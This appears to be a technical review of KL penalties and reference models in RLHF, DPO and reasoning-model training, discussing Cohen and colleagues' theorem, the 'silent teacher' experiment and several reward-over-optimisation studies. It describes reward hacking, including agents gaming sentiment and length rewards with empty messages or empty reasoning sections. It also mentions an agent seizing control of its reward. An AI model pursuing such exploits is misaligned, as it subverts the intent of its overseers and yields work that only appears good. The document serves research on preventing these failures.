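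Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator, a Bayesian predictor. It considers many candidate models $\nu$ of the source, gives each a weight $w$, and averages their predictions for the next action $a$ after a history $h$:

$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\; \nu(a \mid h)$$

After each observed action, a candidate's weight rises or falls according to the probability it gave that action. Two candidates that have made identical predictions so far therefore keep the same relative weight, even if their predictions would differ greatly in new situations.

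Cohen and colleagues study a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all the computer programs that make predictions. A program of $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simpler programs start with more weight. For every program that imitates the source well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens, then switches to another behaviour. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight, and no data from before $E$ can lower that ratio.

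The theorem takes the new behaviour to be the pursuit of reward. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, for example its total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $v$ be any target below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The switching programs need about

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

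extra bits, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The third term is hard to interpret, but $v$ is free, so one can pick a target near the optimum that makes the product easy to describe. Together, the switching programs hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. If $\pi$ is the policy they switch to, the predictor therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. The log ratio can't exceed $\Delta$ bits, so neither can the KL divergence.

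This limit covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and does not depend on how well the source behaved. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, the limit is 69 nats whether the agent takes a hundred more actions or a million. With a penalty of weight beta instead of a fixed limit, the total penalty is at most 69 beta, while the extra reward can keep accumulating.

### Waiting for a new event

The theorem applies once an event occurs that has never happened before. An agent can imitate the reference model until then. Imitation adds nothing to the KL divergence, which accumulates over time, so the agent still has its whole KL budget when the event occurs. The event can be as mundane as reaching a particular time step. An agent could also cause a new event by its own actions, but any actions that are unlikely under the reference model would use some of the budget.

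More training data barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. For example, step one trillion takes hardly more code to describe than step one million. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The largest KL budget that would prevent near-maximal reward therefore also grows extremely slowly.

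Cohen and colleagues assume, separately from the theorem, that near-maximal reward is harmful. They support this with earlier work on rewards that omit things people care about, and with the case of an agent that can get the most reward by seizing control of the reward. The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy with a small KL penalty exists, and an agent would have to be capable enough to find it.

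A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse than a limit on KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.01, a policy could take a forbidden action 1% of the time even if the reference model were a perfect copy of a source that never takes it. Under any finite KL limit, the policy cannot take an action that has zero probability under the reference model.

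### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model without preference training, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

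The team first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in ordinary RLHF. The penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a strategy with high enough reward, and a heavier penalty kept it from learning much. They therefore built a policy network that enforces a KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, which tend to produce empty replies. The classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges use few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it added little divergence. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat limit was too small for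 the agent to change the spacing, and it established silence less reliably.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
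| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The team then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty messages became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. A small divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because a single early change can alter everything that follows.

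Mixtral may have been more permissive than the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, an agent that always does this is more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess about the training data, and the calculation fits the 10-nat agent only roughly because that agent did not always stay silent.

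The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern while incurring little KL penalty. It does not test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence comes from six training runs; the team discarded a seventh whose agent had learned to get much less reward. The trainable part of each policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and they kept that statement in the 2025 conference version.

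### Can normal behaviour be extrapolated?

On the forum LessWrong, David Johnston questioned whether imitation is the weak point. He argued that an agent that can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour there too, though he added that normal behaviour need not be safe. Another commenter replied that rewards extrapolate further than behaviour. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led there.

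The theorem holds even if imitation extrapolates no worse than reward. A Bayesian predictor can correctly assign normal behaviour by far the highest probability and still give the alternative a probability of $2^{-\Delta}$, which an optimiser with a large enough budget can exploit.

Johnston also compared the experiment to adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. He suggested penalising abnormality in high-level summaries of the text as well as in the tokens. But if a program writes the summaries, the divergence between the policy's summaries and the reference model's cannot exceed the divergence between their full texts. A 10-nat limit on conversations therefore already applies to their summaries, so the second penalty would need a tighter limit or a more accurate reference for summaries to have any effect.

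### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed for imitation in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It keeps a set of plausible candidate models and gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate assigns. When the candidates' probabilities differ, these minimums sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

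Suppose three candidates have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the third expects action C:

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Second candidate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Third candidate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 | – |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

A policy that always chooses C is 1.8 nats from the Bayesian average but infinitely far from the cautious imitator. If the set contains the true model of the source, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the source does, so any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is also within $b$ nats of the source. A penalty based on the cautious imitator rules out any action the source might never take, while one based on the Bayesian average rules out only actions the source certainly wouldn't take.

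The protection depends on keeping the true model in the set. A parameter $\alpha$ determines how much weight a candidate needs to stay. To keep the true model with 99% probability, $\alpha$ must be less than 1% of that model's starting weight. If the true model takes a million bits to write down, its starting weight is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the set must admit extremely improbable candidates. The more candidates it admits, the more often they disagree and the imitator has to ask for help.

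Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. The probability therefore can't stay above any fixed positive level forever, but the total number of requests may still grow without limit. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Frequent requests are a particular problem in long texts, because an imitator with a 1% chance of asking at each token would finish a 500-token answer without help only 0.7% of the time.

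Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They mention approximating it with an ensemble of models, but if a mistake could be catastrophic, they would first want good reason to believe that the ensemble includes every important hypothesis about the source. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system can surpass people.

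Later methods that combine several models have a similar drawback. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that withholds an answer when its models agree too little, and warns that their overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, though it can be much larger for short, constrained answers such as yes or no. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that taking the minimum over an ensemble rejected a very large share of samples. It got better results with a rule more permissive than its guarantee allows.

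### When the reference model is too confident

A reference model can also fail by giving too little probability to reasonable behaviour. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots. Their reference policy was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. For each state, it predicted a normal distribution over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In states unlike the demonstrations, the predicted variance should have been high to reflect uncertainty, but it collapsed to nearly zero.

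If the trained policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5. The divergence is 1.6 nats when $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, 12.5 nats when it is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulls the policy hardest toward the reference policy's prediction in the states where that prediction is supported by the least data. The penalty's gradient also grows with $1/\sigma_0^2$, which makes training unstable.

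Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing only the reference policy's variance. They kept its mean fixed at one that achieved 60% of the best performance. Lower variance led to larger penalties and gradients, and to worse or unstable results. Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from exploding but does not solve the problem, because the variance needs to increase away from the data to give the policy room to improve. Rewarding the network for higher variance, penalising large weights and averaging several networks did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

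One solution is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as it gets further from its data. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to open a door, and policies were trained against reference policies with the same mean but different variances. The reference mean alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time. The choice of variance mattered less on a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations, where ensembles were competitive with the Gaussian process.

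These results do not carry over directly to language models, which predict probabilities for separate tokens instead of a normal distribution over movements. But a language model can also be too confident in an unfamiliar context. Suppose the policy can take a good action, a poor one or one that exploits the reward. The cost of always taking an action is the negative logarithm of its reference probability:

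| Reference model (good, poor, exploit) | Always good | Always poor | Always exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too permissive (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.7 nats | 0.9 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Too confident (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 6.9 nats | 0.002 nats | 6.9 nats |

The confident reference model produces equally large penalties for the exploit and the good action. Changing beta multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so no choice of beta can make the penalty smaller for the good action than for the exploit.

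The remedies also conflict. A Gaussian process is itself a Bayesian predictor, and it spreads probability widely where it has no data, the property Cohen and colleagues warn about. In the door task, the freedom this gave the policy helped, because the reward correctly recorded whether the door was open. A reward model trained on comparisons may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations, and the policy could then use that freedom to exploit its errors.

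## Is a stronger penalty safer, and what happens without one?

A larger beta makes every departure from the reference model more expensive, including departures that would improve the policy. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives an ordinary answer with a true reward of 0. It gives an excellent answer, worth 2, 1% of the time, and a flawed answer, worth −2, once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores the ordinary and excellent answers correctly but gives the flawed one a 3. The optimal policies are:

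| Beta | Ordinary | Excellent | Flawed | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 34.6% | 2.6% | 0.64 |
| 0.34 | 18.8% | 68.2% | 12.9% | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 40.2% | 59.6% | −0.39 |

A strong penalty keeps both the flawed answer and the excellent one rare. Mean true reward peaks near beta = 0.34. If the reward model scored the flawed answer at 4, the best beta would be about 0.56, and mean true reward would peak at only 0.31. The best beta therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which developers don't know.

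Early RLHF experiments on language models adjusted beta during training. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert explains that researchers set a target KL divergence and let a controller raise or lower beta by up to 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same divergence, which made them comparable, but someone still had to choose the target. Developers have since returned to a small fixed beta, or to none.

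### The best beta in DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied beta for two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained both on 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 is the judge, with each model's initial version as its reference model. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and corrects for length.

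| Beta | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate |

Both models did better with a much weaker penalty than the beta of 0.1 that earlier projects had used to train them. But halving Tulu 2's best beta made the model worse than it had been before DPO.

The decline did not show up in the preference comparisons. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other one in 60.5% of held-out pairs. At 0.005 this rose to 70.4%, while the benchmark score fell by almost 4 points. A small beta also changed the probabilities of a few tokens drastically, making some about 22,000 times less likely on average. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, so answers became longer.

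The choice of beta can reverse a comparison between methods. ORPO, which uses no reference model, scored 14.7, beating DPO when DPO's beta was 0.1 but losing to it when beta was 0.01.

These results come from small 2023 models, and the best values do not carry over to other models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found that the KL penalty in online training must be tuned separately for each model, even on the same dataset.

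### Stronger reference models

If the penalty limits a policy to responses that are likely under the reference model, a better reference model might raise the limit. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on the same benchmark, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40, as reference models. The table gives the best score over several betas.

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
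|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model needs to be similar to the model being trained, though two models are too few to establish this.

Both successful pairs worked best with a beta of 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best value without a stronger reference model. The optimal policy depends on reward divided by beta, so at a beta of 1 the comparisons move its log odds only a hundredth as far from the reference model's as they would at 0.01. The policy therefore imitates the reference model more closely. Much of the Mistral model's gain may come from imitating a better model, whose score it almost reached.

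### Why a penalty can delay a collapse without preventing it

A policy can also over-optimise a reward that contains no errors. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with checkable answers, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked around step 140 and then fell. They attribute the fall to solution patterns that earned reward on the training problems but did not generalise.

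Training then resumed from the peak checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. Penalties with a beta of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. A beta of 1 prevented it, but accuracy also stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Huang and colleagues' explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), is reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference model's responses and is high when the policy no longer writes responses that the reference model often writes.

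Suppose the reference model uses ten solution methods equally often. A policy that uses one of them 99% of the time, and the others equally, has a reverse KL of 2.2 nats and a forward KL of 3.8. If it uses that method 99.99% of the time, reverse KL rises only to 2.3, while forward KL rises to 8.0. The penalty is based on reverse KL, so it barely increases as the other nine methods disappear. In the experiment, a larger beta sharply reduced reverse KL after 100 more steps but reduced forward KL much more slowly. This result fits the explanation, though it doesn't prove that losing methods caused the drop in accuracy.

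ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. Each group of responses to a problem includes an anchor, a correct solution sampled from the reference model. Adding incorrect solutions too pushed the policy away from the reference model and made training less stable. ARMOR also changes the clipping rule by computing each update from a mixture of policy and reference probabilities, which allows larger steps for tokens with high probability under the reference model. With 90% of the weight on the policy and a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can normally rise to 1.2% in one update. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 30%, it can rise to 1.9%.

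Anchors alone kept training stable but peaked lower than the full method. The mixture alone raised peak accuracy on AIME24 from 37% to over 40%, but accuracy later collapsed. The table compares the best checkpoint before the decline with the result of 200 to 240 more steps of ARMOR, averaged over three competition problem sets.

| Model and original method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Solved within 16 attempts, before | Solved within 16 attempts, after |
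|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% | 70.6% | 72.2% |

Accuracy rose more than the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, so most of the gain seems to come from solving problems more consistently rather than solving new ones. The team chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which makes the gains on that set less reliable. On AIME25, the gains were 2.9, 0.2 and 6.4 points.

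The anchors depend on an answer checker to confirm that they are correct. With a learned reward model, the reference response with the highest score could be an exploit, and replaying it would reinforce the exploit.

### Does conservative DPO lead to more reward hacking later?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strong penalty in DPO makes a policy easier to corrupt in later training. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at betas of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, then trained each policy online on school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true measure was the share of correct answers.

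To measure the damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values and subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They then summed this gap over the run wherever it was positive. The total rose with beta, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. Their explanation is that a larger beta makes the policy's responses less varied, and that the reward models disagree more about these responses, which leaves more errors to exploit.

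Three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering alone is weak evidence. The weight of the online penalty was also proportional to beta, and each policy used its own DPO checkpoint as the reference model. The runs therefore differed in both stages of training, and the experiment can't isolate the first stage's effect.

The measurements give the explanation little support. After DPO, the policies' entropies, which measure how varied their outputs are, were all between 0.81 and 0.82. The most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the others' were. Disagreement between the reward models did increase with beta, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

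The gap is also an unstable measure, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the mean score rises from 0.01 to 1.01, it is 101 times its starting value, but adding 10 points to every score would reduce that ratio to about 1.1. In the run with the smallest beta, the gap fell to about −3 million. This may have happened because the first batch had no correct answers, in which case the formula would divide later accuracy by a tiny constant. The total counts negative gaps as zero, so this run could have a low total even if the measure had stopped being meaningful.

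Sahoo and colleagues also state a proposition that entropy never increases as beta grows, but conclude in their proof that it never decreases. Neither claim is true in general. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward favours the 10% response, lowering beta first evens out the probabilities, which raises entropy, and then concentrates them on the favoured response, which lowers it. The experiment gives developers little reason to choose a smaller beta until someone repeats it with the same online penalty in every run.

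### Training without a reference penalty

In the example with the flawed answer, the penalty helps only because the reward model scores that answer too highly. If every score were correct, lowering beta would always raise the mean true reward. This is one reason many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty when training on verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer instead of predicting a preference. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

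The developers of the open model GLM-5 removed the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", according to *GLM-5* (2026). Lambert reports that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete command-line tasks. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none.

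A policy without a penalty doesn't necessarily keep moving away from its starting point. Lambert shows an OLMo 2 7B run with a beta of zero, in which reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that on-policy training tends to reach solutions close to the original policy when several solutions earn a high reward. That finding concerns forgetting. If the highest reward comes from an exploit, a bias toward nearby solutions won't prevent the policy from learning it.

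Verifiable rewards can have such exploits too. Before Ivison and colleagues repaired their generated tasks, an AI judge flagged 76.4% of them for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% for exposing the answer at the start. Some rewards in GLM-5's reasoning stage came from judge models, which can also make errors.

The penalty remains standard with learned reward models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to policies exploiting the models' errors. Some work with verifiable rewards also keeps it. DeepSeek-R1 used a beta of 0.001, and *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a penalty to stabilise training when problems are scarce.

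*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a beta of 0.0001 prevented this. At that beta, a reward advantage of 0.0014 is enough to raise a one-in-a-million response to a probability of one half at the optimum. A penalty this small hardly restricts where training could end, so it must help by steadying the updates. Reward hacking also occurred in this project. The policy sometimes left its reasoning section empty, and when the team added a reward for length, some responses contained additional empty sections.

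### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Agent developers now worry more about the difference between the policy that generates the responses and the policy that is trained on them. Usually one program generates the text and another computes the updates, and small numerical differences make them assign different probabilities to the same token. Long tasks add to the difference because the policy may be updated several times before an agent finishes. Lambert reports that in the Tmax experiments, instability increased when the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent with fewer than 5.

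GLM-5's training code compares the two programs' probabilities for each token and ignores the token if one probability is more than twice the other. Ivison and colleagues use DPPO, which ignores tokens according to an estimate of the total variation distance, here the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If a token's probability is 0.0001 in one program and 0.0003 in the other, the ratio is 3, so GLM-5's rule ignores the token, although the difference is only 0.0002. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, so GLM-5's rule keeps the token despite a difference of 0.4. DPPO is more likely to ignore the second token than the first.

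Like PPO's clipping, these limits don't tie the policy to a fixed reference model, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. GLM-5's upper clipping limit is 28% per update. At that rate, a token's probability could grow from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 updates.

### Replacing the reference model with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether rewarding variety could replace the reference model. They removed the KL penalty and added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the optimal policy is

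$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\alpha}}$$

An entropy bonus doesn't use the reference probabilities, so a response is not penalised for being rare under the reference model. In the summarisation example, response C, which the reward model overrates, gets 94% of the probability with an entropy bonus at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 37.5% under a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible string the same probability, even though most strings are nonsense.

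They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with human-written summaries. Their bonus also divided each response's log probability by its length. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well with a KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every bonus they tried. At a tenth of that rate, its summaries won about 50% of comparisons, up from between 30% and 35% before training. But the model did about equally well with no bonus, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate.

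Without a KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, but with one it performed well at a rate 20 times higher. The two model sizes ended at almost the same KL divergence from their reference models, but only the larger one collapsed, so a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Reducing PPO's clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse.

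Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the successful ones, so the entropy bonus rewarded a change that accompanied failure. Çağatan and Akgün therefore tried penalising entropy instead. The penalty prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model, but in the larger one it either prevented learning or failed to stop the collapse.

Reference-free training works better on fixed comparisons. One such method, SimPO, uses the policy's average log probability per token as the reward and requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from the entropy objective and suggest that the fixed data and the margin provide some of the stability that a reference model would. In DPO, the reference model's log probability ratio between the two responses acts as a margin for each pair. They found that the average of this ratio over each batch stayed within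 a narrow range, so a constant could approximate it.

Liu and colleagues removed only the reference model from the DPO loss, without adding length normalisation or a margin. Their Mistral model did worse than with DPO, scoring 12.84 compared with 16.25 for DPO at its best beta, and its answers were about twice as long.

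## Does it help to update the reference model during training?

A fixed reference model resists good changes as well as bad ones, but a policy without one is freer to exploit a learned reward model. A possible compromise is to keep the penalty and let the reference model follow the policy. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $\tau$ training steps, which resets the KL divergence to zero. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after every step:

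$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original reference weights make up 40% of the blend after one step and about 1% after five. By then, the reference model is nearly a copy of the current policy.

### Trust Region DPO

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of update to DPO, IPO and KTO. KTO is a related method whose loss treats preferred and dispreferred responses separately. They call the results Trust Region methods, after algorithms that limit each step to a region around the current point.

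Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model because DPO training slows down as margins grow. Each comparison's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and the curvature of the loss shrinks in the same way. They suspect that this traps some policies, because a nearly flat loss does little to reverse the decline once both responses in a comparison have started to lose probability. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to zero, which returns the factor to 0.5 for every comparison.

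This hypothesis is incomplete. The renewed pull still depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so an update changes the strength of that pull but not which policies fit the comparisons. The curvature argument is also weaker for IPO, because part of the IPO loss's curvature may not shrink.

A small experiment supports the hypothesis. It reuses the task in which a policy makes three consecutive choices and trains on a single comparison. Across 100 runs, ordinary DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the comparison. With reference updates, those sequences lost probability and the preferred sequence gained it. Ordinary KTO did not move probability to sequences outside the comparison, so it did not need the updates to prevent this.

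The results on real tasks are less consistent. GPT-4 compared responses to 500 prompts per task from Pythia models trained with Trust Region DPO and with ordinary DPO. The soft updates used $\alpha = 0.6$ and the hard updates used $\tau = 512$. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model size | Update | Dialogue: wins / losses against DPO | Summaries: wins / losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
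| 2.8B | Soft | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
| 2.8B | Hard | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
| 6.9B | Soft | 35.0% / 40.6% | 40.0% / 47.8% |
| 6.9B | Hard | 39.6% / 37.4% | 49.4% / 41.0% |
| 12B | Soft | 40.0% / 36.0% | 43.8% / 45.0% |
| 12B | Hard | 39.4% / 34.2% | 42.0% / 45.6% |

Updating the reference model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. With 500 prompts, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. Only two gaps are larger, and both favour updating. At the listed batch size, one pass over the summarisation data takes about 573 steps, so the hard update happened only once, near the end.

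The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B. When training started from a base model fine-tuned on general chat, ordinary DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, compared with 27.3 for soft updates and 27.7 for hard ones. IPO rose from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates and 28.1 with hard ones. DPO improved less when training started from the stronger Instruct version, from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for the ordinary methods from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so some of these gaps may come from differences between the two projects' training runs.

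The results depend heavily on the update settings. On the Llama base model, the score rose from 17.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 27.3 at $\alpha = 0.8$, but training became unstable at 0.9. Training was also unstable with hard updates more frequent than every 16 steps. On Pythia dialogue, copying the policy into the reference model every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%. A reference model that follows the policy too closely seems to be harmful, but nobody has explained why a soft update with $\alpha = 0.8$ worked well even though it follows the policy more closely than copying every 16 steps does.

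### Why resets should only loosen the penalty

The formula for the optimum suggests that updating the reference model can't achieve anything new. Suppose training reaches the optimum in each round, and a hard update, or reset, then makes that optimum the next reference model. The policy after round $k$ is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{k-1}$, then for $\pi_{k-2}$, and so on back to the initial reference model gives

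$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/(\beta/k)}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of weight $\beta/k$. In the summarisation example, where the reward model overrates response C, rounds at beta = 2 give:

| Rounds | Equivalent beta | Probability of C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
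| 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 75% | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 94% | −0.88 |

Each round multiplies C's advantage by the same factor, so more rounds push its probability towards 100%. The penalty also understates how far the policy has moved from the original reference model. After the second round, the KL divergence is 0.28 nats from the current reference model but 0.89 nats from the original.

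One result from Gorbatovski and colleagues is close to this rule. On the dialogue data, Trust Region DPO with a beta of 0.03 ended about as far from the initial model as ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.01. Copying the policy into the reference model every 512 steps divides that run into three rounds, and 0.03 divided by 3 is 0.01. The match may be a coincidence, since these runs don't reach their optima. The two policies also differed in ways the rule doesn't predict. GPT-4 rated the Trust Region policy higher, and that policy gave more probability to both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, so it had moved less probability to other responses.

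### Resets against fixed and falling penalties

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested why resetting the reference model helps. They took the resets from ProRL, a 2025 project on long training runs for reasoning models, which used them to stop the KL term from outweighing the reward. If that were the main benefit, reducing beta, the weight on the KL term, would work just as well.

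The experiments used GRPO to train policies on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and summaries. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models. The reference model was reset every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold reward model scored each policy's summaries higher than the dataset's own.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
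|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
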